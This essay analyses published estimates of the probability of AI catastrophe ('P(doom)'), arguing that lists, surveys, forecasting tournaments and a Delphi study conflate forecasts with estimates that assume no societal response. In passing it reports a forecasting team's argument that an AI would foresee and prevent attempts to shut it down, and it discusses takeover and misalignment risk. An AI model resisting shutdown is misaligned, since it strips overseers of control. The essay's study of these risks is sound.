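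Readers of the database disagreed about which kind of estimate is more useful. One imagined Alice telling Bob that there is a 5% chance everyone will die from some danger. Bob may decide that Alice is a crackpot, or he may accept the 5% as something nobody can change, since it already includes whatever he and the rest of humanity will do. If Alice says instead that there is a 10% chance unless humanity takes the danger seriously, Bob is more likely to think about it. Aird replied that Alice could explain that her 5% was a forecast and say how far greater effort would lower it. He added that the 10% is also incomplete, because the risk might still be 10% even if humanity took the danger very seriously. He seems right that neither number alone is enough to tell how far effort can reduce the risk, so there is good reason to ask people for both.

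Another reader asked whether the figures assumed "all possible prevention measures", which would mean nobody could reduce the risk further. They don't, but the question shows that readers can easily mistake a forecast for the lowest achievable risk.

Aird later regretted that the database draws more attention to people's numbers than to their exact phrasing and its context. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a list that relies heavily on his database, partly avoids this by describing what each person was estimating. It was last changed in December 2023. Six of its 25 rows specify how much effort people make to prevent a catastrophe. They come from three of the 15 people listed: Shah, the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave, and Andrew Critch, who founded the Center for Applied Rationality. Shah has three rows, at 5%, 10% and 33–70%, and the compilers mark only the 5% as his current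 best guess.

### The public lists

Lists made for a wider audience usually give a name and a percentage. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of powerful AI, publishes a *List of p(doom) values* that also includes dangers such as a year of weekly BASE jumping for comparison. PauseAI cautions readers that people define doom differently and often give no time horizon, but it does not mention what response from society each estimate assumes. Of the 22 people named on the list, only PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, has a note that bears on this. According to his note, his "remaining 60%" consists largely of "we can pause".

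Meindertsma's 40% is therefore a forecast that includes the chance of a pause, and it implies a much higher risk without one. Suppose that a pause would remove the danger completely and has a 50% chance of happening. The 40% chance of catastrophe then falls entirely within the other 50%, so the risk without a pause is 80%. If a pause accounts for the whole 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the risk without one is 100%.

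A chart on Simon Fraser University's website, *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, accompanies a book on AI and human extinction by William Leiss and Richard Smith. It comes closer to addressing the problem, because its caption warns that "conditional framing" varies along with definitions and time horizons. It also groups people by whether they think external control of AI would be sufficient. But a forecast depends on both whether control would work and whether anyone will impose it. Someone who believes control would suffice might still give a high estimate because they doubt it will be imposed.

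Compilers also rely on one another. Another chart, Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, refers readers to PauseAI for compiled estimates. If one compiler leaves out an assumption, the next can omit it too, and the only way to recover it is to go back to what each person said.

Doing so sometimes reveals that the number was never an estimate. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2022 about a "nearcast", a scenario in which AI capable of transforming society arrives very soon. He said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario below 10% or above 90%. This now circulates without the scenario as Karnofsky's own P(doom) of 10–90%, although he was criticizing other people's overconfidence, not making a forecast.

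Such lists usually put the estimate of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, above 95%. The title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim, where "it" is a machine far more intelligent than people. The claim doesn't apply if a halt stops everyone from building such a machine, and the title doesn't include a probability for that halt. Someone who fully accepts the claim but thinks a lasting halt is as likely as not should forecast about 50%. On AI Impacts' list, Soares gave a 77% chance in 2021 of a catastrophe by 2070, using a model that allows for the possibility that nobody can build such systems by then. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the book's website, raises concerns about assigning a single "p(doom)".

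The gap between Yudkowsky's 95% and Meindertsma's 40% may mostly reflect a disagreement about politics rather than about AI, since Meindertsma's estimate could be just as high assuming no pause.

According to AI Impacts, Critch gave both versions in 2023: an 80% chance that humanity would not survive the next 50 years, and more than 90% without a major international effort to regulate how people use AI. His response factor is therefore between 0.8 and 0.89. Even this small relative reduction in risk at least doubles humanity's chance of survival, from under 10% to 20%. In a debate in November 2024 he gave 85%. This lies between his two earlier answers, so it is unclear from the number alone whether he had become more pessimistic or had moved toward assuming no such effort.

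The clearest recent statement comes from the developer known as 15, who created the speech generator 15.ai. On 9 September 2026 he posted that his P(doom) was below 1%. The next day he posted that he put extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% because he expects that "humanity will always find ways to intervene". His estimate is therefore response-inclusive and does not measure how dangerous AI would be if people did not intervene. Anyone who copied the figure from the first post could not have known that it assumed intervention.

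Other recent figures come with less explanation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". A year later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the same company, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger specified an outcome and a deadline, but neither man said what he assumed governments or companies would do.

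In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, put the risk at above 50% as his independent impression and 10–20% all things considered. The second figure is lower because it allows for what other experts believe, not because it assumes a response from society. Shah's 90% for safety was also an independent impression. A list that mixes the two kinds of estimate has a further inconsistency, because some people have already moved toward their colleagues' views before the estimates are averaged.

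Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, said in 2023 that he estimated about a 20% probability of a catastrophic outcome. His inputs included a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a greater than 50% likelihood that AI, or people using it, would turn against humanity on a large scale. Their product is more than 25%, so something else must have lowered his estimate. It may have been the chance that society defends itself, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

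| Person | Statement | Society's response |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (2026) | Below 1% for extinction by 2100, because people will intervene | Included |
| Meindertsma (undated) | 40%, with the rest largely "we can pause" | Included |
| Critch (2023) | 80%, or above 90% without major international regulation | Both versions given |
| Yudkowsky (2025) | If anyone builds it, everyone dies | Business as usual in one respect: no successful halt |
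| Hubinger (2026) | Above 10% for extinction within a decade | Unstated |
| Amodei (2025) | 25% that things go very badly | Unstated |
| Hinton (2024) | 10–20%, or above 50% before deferring to others | Unstated |
| Bengio (2023) | About 20% for a catastrophic outcome | Unstated |

Four of the eight can't be classified, and the share would probably be higher in a less selective sample, since several of these people were included because they had said something about society's response. From PauseAI's list alone, a reader could not classify 21 of the 22 named people, though some of them may have explained themselves elsewhere. The remaining estimates aren't necessarily forecasts, because someone may have left out a condition, as Shah's case shows.

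The average of Shah's, Gleave's and Critch's estimates depends on which response from society is assumed. AI Impacts records Gleave's 2019 estimates that AI would cause "a significant risk of harm" as 60–70% without AI safety efforts, 30–40% with median efforts and 10–20% in the best case. Using the middle of his ranges and the lower bound of Critch's "above 90%", the estimates with the response removed are 10% for Shah, 65% for Gleave and 90% for Critch, with a mean of 55%. With an expected or middling response, they are 5%, 35% and 80%, with a mean of 40%. A compiler could report either mean as the average view of the same three people. The 55% also combines different baselines, because Shah's figure leaves out longtermists, Gleave's leaves out AI safety efforts generally, and Critch's leaves out a major international regulatory effort.

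## Surveys and tournaments that leave the response unstated

A survey avoids some of the problems with lists of individual estimates because everyone answers the same question at about the same time. But respondents usually give one number each without explanation, and no later exchange reveals their assumptions, as one did for Shah. Most large surveys of AI risk don't tell respondents what to assume about society's response, and the published results rarely show what each person assumed.

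### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 round. Its 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those contacted, had all recently published at one of six leading venues. AI Impacts wrote three versions of its question about extinction and gave each respondent at most one.

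In the general version of the question, 1,321 people gave the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Another version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the 661 people who answered it gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. The last version limited the general question to the next 100 years, and the 655 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

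None of the three extinction questions mentions what governments, companies or researchers might do about the danger. Read literally, each is a request for a forecast, because it concerns the probability of an event and states no condition. But elsewhere in the survey, respondents who estimated when machines would outperform people at every task had to assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". A law that halted AI research would arguably be such a disruption. Someone who made that assumption for one answer could easily carry it over to the extinction questions, which include no instruction to drop it.

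Extinction through loss of control is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Yet the mean for the version about control was 3.2 percentage points higher than for the general version. That gap is well over twice its standard error (about 1.2 points), and the 2022 survey found a gap in the same direction. Perhaps the wording led people to picture a world where attempts to control AI have already failed, while the general version left room for them to succeed. Or people may find a disaster more believable when given a specific cause.

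The format of a question can change an estimate as much as assuming a plausible response from society. The survey also asked people to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task will exist, and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. That assumption should raise the estimated risk, if it changes it at all, and "extremely bad" covers at least as much as extinction. But the mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9%, a little over half the 16.2% from the general question. Ord's estimate of total risk falls by a similar proportion when he includes the response he expects from society.

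About 70% of respondents thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it does now. AI Impacts didn't ask whether they expected this to happen, even though a forecast depends on that expectation.

AI Impacts carried out its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, 19,874 invitations brought 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Answers to the general question now had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. AI Impacts also pooled the answers to all three versions, which gave a mean of 18.2% for 1,489 people. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, gives a median of 10% for the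 same group. The pooled figures combine an event with no deadline, an event with a particular cause and an event within a century, and none of the three versions includes a stated assumption about society's response.

The median for the general question doubled in a year, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median of 5% can jump to 10% as soon as half the respondents answer 10% or more. In 2023, between 41% and 51% did so, depending on the version of the question, and in the pooled 2024 answers 51% did. A few people in every hundred may have been enough to double the median. They may have become more worried about AI, or they may have lost confidence that anyone would act. Keeping the wording the same doesn't help to separate these explanations. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all the questions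 as identical to those of 2016 and 2022, but business as usual included far more regulation and safety research by 2024 than it had in 2016. Some cost-benefit models nevertheless use the medians as a starting risk.

One later survey did change the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard answered the general question with a parenthetical added. It included the word "unimpeded", presumably meaning AI development that nobody restrains. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%, and the median fell in the 40–60% range. But the paper gives other possible reasons for the difference: the audience had chosen to attend an event on this subject, its members picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys. Giving half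 the audience the original wording would have isolated the effect of the new wording.

### Bensinger's question about safety research

In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) surveyed people who study the long-term effects of AI at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organizations, and received 44 responses. He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research. The median answer was 20%. He also asked how likely the same loss of value was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer to that question was 30% and the mean was about 40%.

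Unlike the AI Impacts questions, Bensinger's question about research mentions society's response. It covers catastrophes caused by too little research, but doesn't specify how much research to assume. Respondents don't have to suppose that research stays at its 2021 level, so their answers are not business-as-usual estimates. Someone who expects researchers to solve the problem in time should answer close to zero, however dangerous AI would be if they stopped work. The answers aren't response-inclusive estimates of the total risk either, because they leave out catastrophes that more research would not have prevented, such as a government using perfectly obedient AI to seize power permanently or a company ignoring precautions that researchers had already worked out.

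Suppose an expert has a business-as-usual estimate of 30% and a forecast of 20%, and thinks that 5 of those 20 points come from catastrophes that no amount of research would prevent. Her answer to Bensinger should then be 15%, the part of the forecast that enough research would have removed. Pooling it with other people's 30% or 20% would add another kind of estimate to the average.

The word "enough" is also ambiguous. An expert who believes that no achievable amount of research could make AI safe might attribute all of the risk to insufficient research, or none of it.

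Another survey that year covered many of the same organizations, and its 75 respondents estimated the probability of existential catastrophe due to AI from any cause, including misuse. That is a broader event than either of Bensinger's, so the estimates should have been higher, but the median was 10% and the mean 23%. Bensinger suggested that the answer choices had influenced people, since fourteen were below 10% and only two were above 90%. His survey also had a larger share of MIRI staff (5 of the 27 people who named an employer, compared with 1 of 43 in the other), and their median answer was 70% on his question about AI systems not doing what was intended. These differences could explain the gap even if everyone in both surveys had assumed the same response from society.

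### What the tournament's forecasters argued

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is more informative because its participants had to explain their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 experts on various risks and 80 superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. Participants worked in teams, tried to persuade one another and revised their estimates. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, later collected the results and arguments on AI.

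Participants estimated the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 and 2100. For 2100 the median was 3% among 29 AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Neither question mentions society's response.

The institute did specify a level of effort in a question about how to divide $50 billion among different risks, where it told participants to assume that no government, organization or private individual was spending anything to avoid catastrophes. The probability questions have no such instruction. Because they have a deadline and the institute rewarded accuracy, participants had good reason to treat them as plain forecasts. But nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so for dates after 2030 the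 institute scored participants on how well they predicted each other's answers. This rewarded them for knowing what others assumed about society's response, whether or not the assumption was reasonable.

Each team summarized its members' arguments, and Hadshar quotes from nine teams. Four of them gave action beyond current practice as a reason for low forecasts, but also recorded reasons to doubt that such action would happen or work.

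| Team | Reason for a lower forecast | Reason for a higher forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 336 | The world's military powers would try to stop a hostile AI | People judge risks badly and may get few chances to correct a mistake |
| 337 | Regulation will develop if AI becomes a risk | Regulation isn't possible, and people may dismiss so strange a threat |
| 339 | Safety research will keep growing and may bring breakthroughs | AI may become powerful too quickly for people to control |
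| 341 | Governments could restrict dangerous research, and people will see the risks in time | An AI would foresee attempts to shut it down and prevent them |

Members of two other teams expected people to keep AI away from dangerous systems. One in team 338 thought there would always be a human in the loop, and one in team 344 saw no reason to give AI control of nuclear weapons. It is hard to tell whether they expected society to adapt or to continue what it was already doing, since nobody had given AI such control in 2022. A member of team 344 also thought safety research was falling behind, citing an earlier forecasting contest in which people underestimated AI progress on most tests but overestimated it on the one test related to safety.

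None of the passages Hadshar quotes mentions a warning event, such as a smaller AI disaster that alarms the public. The closest is team 337's remark that regulation would develop "if/when AI become a risk", which doesn't explain how people would recognize the risk.

Their arguments show that people whose estimates went into the same median expected very different responses, but this doesn't mean that some of them gave business-as-usual estimates. The members of team 337 who thought regulation impossible had considered a response and put its probability near zero, so their forecast was almost the same number as their business-as-usual estimate. Their optimistic teammates also made forecasts, but gave regulation a higher probability. Pooling the two groups' estimates is legitimate because both answered the same question, even though they disagreed about politics.

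Estimates that assume business as usual are more likely to come from people who never considered society's response. The arguments Hadshar quotes from teams 340 and 343 concern whether anyone will build sufficiently advanced AI and whether it could kill nearly everyone. Someone who considered only those questions may have held society's effort fixed without noticing. The summaries don't show whether this happened, because they don't match arguments to individual forecasts and may leave out whatever a team took for granted. They may also reflect only a few people's views. One participant wrote in a comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten that only about a third of their group had joined the discussion.

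Another participant noted that the documents given to forecasters included Ord's 10% for AI, and suspected that many people had treated it as the pessimistic extreme and stayed below it. Ord's figure already includes the response he expects, so anyone who started from it and went lower because governments would regulate AI counted the effect of regulation twice. There is no record of anyone doing so, but forecasters who saw only the number could easily have made the mistake.

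A survey after the tournament asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070 and then estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, so the gap between the groups narrowed from about ninefold to sixfold. The comparison is imperfect because the later question covered extinction from any cause, but it suggests that part of the original disagreement was about when the technology will arrive. A similar question about society's response could have shown how much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about that response, but the institute didn't ask one.

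### Newer panels

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a round held in May and June 2026. Panelists estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. The median expert puts the risk at 2% if progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

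These scenarios specify the technology but not society's response, which still affects the estimates. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel argued that rapid progress is dangerous partly because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt, so the fivefold increase combines the effect of more capable AI with that of a weaker response. Some panelists also expected warning events to bring protective rules before a catastrophe could kill so many people, so their estimates include a response even in the rapid scenario. The summary doesn't report their estimates or how many of them there were.

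Combining the two figures into an overall forecast also requires probabilities for the scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, from the panel's earlier work, reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say in 2030 that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. This is a prediction of how other people will vote, so it can't be used as the probability of rapid progress. The institute first reported it as a probability and corrected the wording after a reader objected.

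The 2026 round comes closer than the other surveys to measuring society's response. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Such an event could serve as a warning. If the same people answered these questions and the one on catastrophe, the institute could check whether those who expect restrictions give catastrophe a lower probability.

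But restricting releases is only a small part of what society might do. Some panelists thought governments would be slow to restrict releases because companies would hold back dangerous systems voluntarily. These panelists may expect a strong response from society even though they gave a low probability of government action. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as a restriction on release because Anthropic had already released the models.

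People who lead work on AI safety give much higher numbers. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, the organizers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the range was 5% to 95%. The question doesn't mention society's response, and the published comments are mostly about what counts as disempowerment. Some respondents would not count a future in which people willingly hand control to successors who share their values.

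One attendee did address the response, writing that it was especially important to prepare now so that a crisis short of catastrophe would lead to useful action. This attendee suspected that the outcome would depend heavily on those preparations. For anyone who thinks this way, a forecast depends partly on what the other people at the summit do. When choosing which work most needed more resources, attendees favored advocacy and policy over technical research. This suggests they think the response can be improved, but it doesn't show how much improvement their 25% estimate assumes.

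### How much the assumptions could explain

The tournament's medians for extinction by 2100, 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, differ almost eightfold. Suppose the groups agree completely, but every expert gave a business-as-usual estimate and every superforecaster included society's response. The response factor would then have to be about one eighth. A response that removed the risk altogether would have to be about 87% likely, and a less effective one would have to be likelier still, but few people are that confident in governments.

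A factor of one half, which Ord's totals and Shah's original estimates imply, explains much less. Correcting for the different assumptions would reduce an eightfold gap to fourfold, and only if the experts had all ignored the response and the superforecasters had all included it, which is unlikely. If the reverse were true, putting everyone on the same baseline would widen the gap to about sixteenfold.

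The gap is larger in a follow-up to the tournament, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The study brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the risk at 20% and the skeptical group at 0.12%. Society's response could explain the whole gap only if a near-perfect response had a probability above 99%. The two estimates are more than seven doublings apart, and halving the worried group's figure would remove only one of them.

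Different assumptions about society's response could account for a larger share of the difference between people whose estimates are closer together. If one researcher in the AI Impacts survey answered 5% and another 10%, a factor of one half could explain the whole difference, but it can't explain the full spread of answers. In 2023 the middle half of answers to the general question covered 19 percentage points around a median of 5%. The lower end of that range can't be above 5%, so the upper end must be at least 4.8 times the lower end.

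Wording and format can also produce differences larger than any of these. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of the odds of improbable events. AI researchers are probably less suggestible, but a twofold difference due to society's response would be hard to detect among such effects.

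Unstated assumptions therefore seem likely to explain a modest part of the disagreement between the most and least worried groups, and possibly a large part of the disagreement among people in the middle. The surveys can't show how much of it these assumptions explain, because each person gave one number that depends on at least two beliefs. An answer of 5% could come from someone who thinks the risk is 5% and never considered a response, someone who started at 10% and halved it to allow for a response, or someone who thinks AI would be 50% likely to cause a catastrophe without a response but expects society to remove nine tenths of the danger. For the tournament, the institute might learn something by matching individual forecasters' comments to their numbers. For the AI Impacts surveys, someone would have to ask the same researchers what their answer would be if society did nothing new.

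## Studies that ask for the risk with and without a response

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how likely AI was to cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if organizations and governments carried on as they were, and how likely if they made reasonable efforts to reduce the danger.

### The Delphi study

In a Delphi study, a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and sees the group's anonymous answers and reasons in between. Saeri and colleagues collected the first answers in September 2025. In October and again in November, they showed the experts the whole group's answers and written reasons and let them revise, and 214 people completed all three rounds. The questions covered 24 risks, from loss of privacy to AI systems pursuing goals of their own. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the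 number of experts per risk ranges from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, once for each of two scenarios. The business-as-usual scenario assumes that organizations and governments keep doing what they already do but "do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". The pragmatic mitigations scenario assumes that they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The experts' answers for the first scenario are close to a business-as-usual estimate, b, and their answers for the second estimate a, the risk given one kind of response.

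The highest level of harm, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a similar scale, such as global democratic collapse. Experts who expected several types of harm had to base their answer on the most severe, according to MIT FutureTech, which led the study. The threshold for catastrophic harm is much lower than human extinction, or even the death of a tenth of humanity. One participant pointed out that a million software engineers on $100,000 a year would lose $100 billion if AI put them out of work for a year, which could happen in a future that goes well overall. Others wrote that losses from fraud and cyberattacks were already above the threshold. People who believe that should give catastrophic harm a high probability in both scenarios.

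Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it was still at least 5% for all 24, but above 10% for only five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. The table gives the six risks for which both averages are available. Most of the averages come from Saeri and colleagues, and the business-as-usual figure for environmental harm comes from *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, published by the marketing news site PPC Land.

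| Risk | Business as usual (b) | Pragmatic mitigations (a) | a/b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 0.56 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 0.57 |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 0.61 |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 0.53 |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 0.71 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 0.42 |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm from what AI systems can do, whether caused by misuse, misalignment or accident. It overlaps with the risks from weapons and from misalignment, so the rows can't be added. The estimates are also uncertain. The 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks under business as usual runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, and Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than experts in general.

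Even when a study labels both estimates, the label can be dropped when a result is repeated. The paper's abstract mentions business as usual when it gives the result for 18 of 24 risks, but its conclusion gives the same result without the condition. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for a wider audience, puts the result in a headline and adds "under current trajectories" underneath. That phrase has the same ambiguity Ord ran into, since a trajectory could include new safeguards every year.

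A companion paper, *Unmitigated?* (2026), compares the experts' views with the AI risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge. It uses only the business-as-usual estimates, on the grounds that few companies acknowledge the risks. A footnote gives the full definition, but the main text describes the scenario as one where companies do not implement AI-specific mitigations. That description leaves out governments and the word "additional", so a reader could take it to mean a world with no safeguards.

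### From the ratios to a forecast

The response factor also depends on r, the probability that the mitigations happen, so it is not the same as the last column of the table. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for r.

The forecast depends heavily on how likely the mitigations are. Suppose a forecaster agrees with the panel's averages for dangerous capabilities, and the chance of mitigations does not depend on how dangerous AI turns out to be. If she thinks the mitigations are 25% likely, her forecast is 19.1% and her response factor is 0.89. At 75%, these fall to 14.4% and 0.67. Multiplying the business-as-usual figure by 0.56 would give 12%, which is her forecast only if she considers the mitigations certain.

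The paper does discuss whether companies will act, and its argument suggests a low r for voluntary efforts. A developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone, so Saeri and colleagues conclude that voluntary action is insufficient without outside pressure. But this is their own reasoning about incentives and can't substitute for the panel's estimate.

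The true forecast might fall outside these two figures. An international halt to the most advanced systems would go well beyond "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts and might lower the risk below 12%. Companies could also do less than they were doing in autumn 2025, which neither scenario covers. Saeri and colleagues cite a 2026 Time report headlined "Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge" as an example of how self-regulation may fail.

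The ratios also come from averages, which can hide what individual experts believe. For example, in a hypothetical panel of two, one expert lowers their estimate of the risk from 40% to 24% when told to assume mitigations, a ratio of 0.6, and the other lowers theirs from 2% to 0.2%, a ratio of 0.1. Their averages are 21% and 12.1%, almost the same as the real panel's for weapons and cyberattacks. The ratio of these averages is 0.58, close to the first expert's ratio because that expert's estimates are much larger, even though the second expert thinks mitigations would remove nine tenths of the risk.

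The largest falls in percentage points were for risks that started high. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, that work to reduce them may already be under way, or that higher estimates may have more room to fall. Comparing ratios partly corrects for this last possibility. The estimated risk from dangerous capabilities fell by about 10 points and the risk from power centralization by only 7, but the proportions remaining were similar, at 0.56 and 0.61.

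Competitive dynamics still stands out at 0.42, and one reason may be how the scenario is defined. The risk is that developers or countries race one another and release unsafe systems. Telling experts to assume that organizations and governments make efforts to address risks from AI already rules out some of that behavior. The same applies to governance failure, another of the 24 risks, which the study defines as regulation that fails to keep pace with AI. For these risks, a low ratio may show only that the assumed response is the opposite of the risk, not that experts know of an effective remedy.

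### What the experts imagined

Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short. They feared that a more specific description, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor people on numbers whose practical meaning even experts couldn't judge. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have imagined different policies, which adds noise to the comparison. Participants in a six-person trial took "pragmatic mitigations" to mean realistic near-term measures.

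The written comments in the supplement show that experts had quite different responses in mind. For dangerous capabilities, one expert listed controls on computing power, mandatory tests before release, incident reporting and limits tied to what a system can do. For misalignment, another wrote that much of the reduction would come from slowing AI progress and forcing companies to adopt basic internal security. A third thought the pragmatic answer to AI cyberattacks was for every side to have the same capability, so that attack and defense roughly balanced. An expert on excessive reliance on AI objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that nobody limits safety at nuclear plants to what is cheap.

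A mandatory slowdown and a balance of cyber weapons are very different responses, so the experts evidently disagreed about what the scenario contained. The Delphi method is meant to clear up such misunderstandings, but this one remained in the second and third rounds, when the experts wrote these comments after reading one another's reasons.

Some comments suggest that experts did not accept the assumption. One expert on false information saw "no realistic chance" that governments would create the right incentives, and asked why companies would then act, "even if it is feasible". This is a reason for a low r, but the expert was supposed to assume that the efforts happen. Another, writing about discrimination, kept a 20% chance of severe harm in the mitigated scenario because companies might apply the measures unevenly or get around them. This is more defensible, since efforts can happen and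 still work badly, but it shows how hard it is to separate the chance of a response from its effect. Experts who allowed for inaction in the second answer gave a number between a and the forecast risk. If many did so, the true a/b is lower than the value in the table.

Asking about the scenarios with and without mitigations side by side may have affected the answers. The probability of catastrophe is lower in the mitigated scenario for every risk in the table, and average severity fell for all 24 risks by a similar amount, between 0.36 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale. Experts may think that moderate efforts would help about equally with every risk, or they may have felt that the second number ought to be smaller and subtracted a convenient amount. One participant noticed shifts of about 5 points in the ratings for overreliance on AI and wondered how much bias such round numbers reflected.

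The comments are also a poor guide to the averages. Before the last round, experts on misalignment could read an AI-generated summary of 12 comments, which said that "skepticism dominates" about pragmatic mitigations. The panel's average still fell by almost half. The people who commented may have been more doubtful than the rest, or they may have meant that 9% over five years is still far too high. The supplement only occasionally includes an individual's estimates both with and without mitigations. One expert on the loss of human agency gave catastrophic harm a 10% chance under business as usual and 5% with mitigations, reasoning that cheap measures seldom deal with gradual disempowerment.

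### Separating the technology from the safeguards

The two scenarios in the Delphi study do not specify the state of the technology, so an expert who expects AI to advance quickly and one who expects it to stall can give different answers even if they picture the same policies. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, varied the technology and the response separately. It concerns whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, could help someone cause an epidemic.

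The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They estimated the risk that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then said how their estimates would change if LLMs acquired certain capabilities, and under various safeguards. The median expert's baseline was 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% if LLMs had several new capabilities, including the ability to match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

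The ratio between the two conditional estimates, 0.3% and 1.5%, measures how much the technology raises the risk, so it is not a response factor. The effect of the safeguards comes from comparing 1.5% with an estimate that assumes the same capabilities with the safeguards in place. Comparing that estimate with the 0.3% baseline would mix the effect of the safeguards with the effect of the technology. For example, if safeguards lowered an expert's estimate from 1.5% to 0.5%, they would remove two thirds of the risk, even though 0.5% is still above the baseline.

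The baseline needs care too. If the 0.3% is a plain forecast for 2028, it already includes the chance that LLMs reach these capabilities. Someone who gave both median answers could then put that chance at no more than 20%, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk accounts for the whole 0.3%, leaving nothing for epidemics in a world where LLMs fall short. A person who thought the capabilities were certain to arrive should have given 1.5% for both. (The two medians may come from different people, so the limit applies only to an individual who gave both.)

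The baseline also includes epidemics that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose it would stay at 0.3% without the new capabilities, so that AI adds 1.2 percentage points. A safeguard that removed all the risk AI adds and nothing else would leave 0.3%, so a/b would be 0.2 rather than zero. A measure that also made ordinary laboratory accidents or attacks less likely could lower the ratio further. A ratio calculated from total risk therefore differs from one calculated from the risk due to AI, just as we can't tell from Ord's halving of total risk what he expects for AI alone.

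The institute later asked forecasters to predict the result of a randomized trial by the organization Active Site, which tested how access to LLMs affected people's laboratory skill. The follow-up, Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 after seeing the result. The forecasters' estimates also moved closer together after they learned the result and read one another's forecasts. The drop in the estimates did not require government action, so a modeler comparing them with the earlier ones should not attribute the change to society's response.

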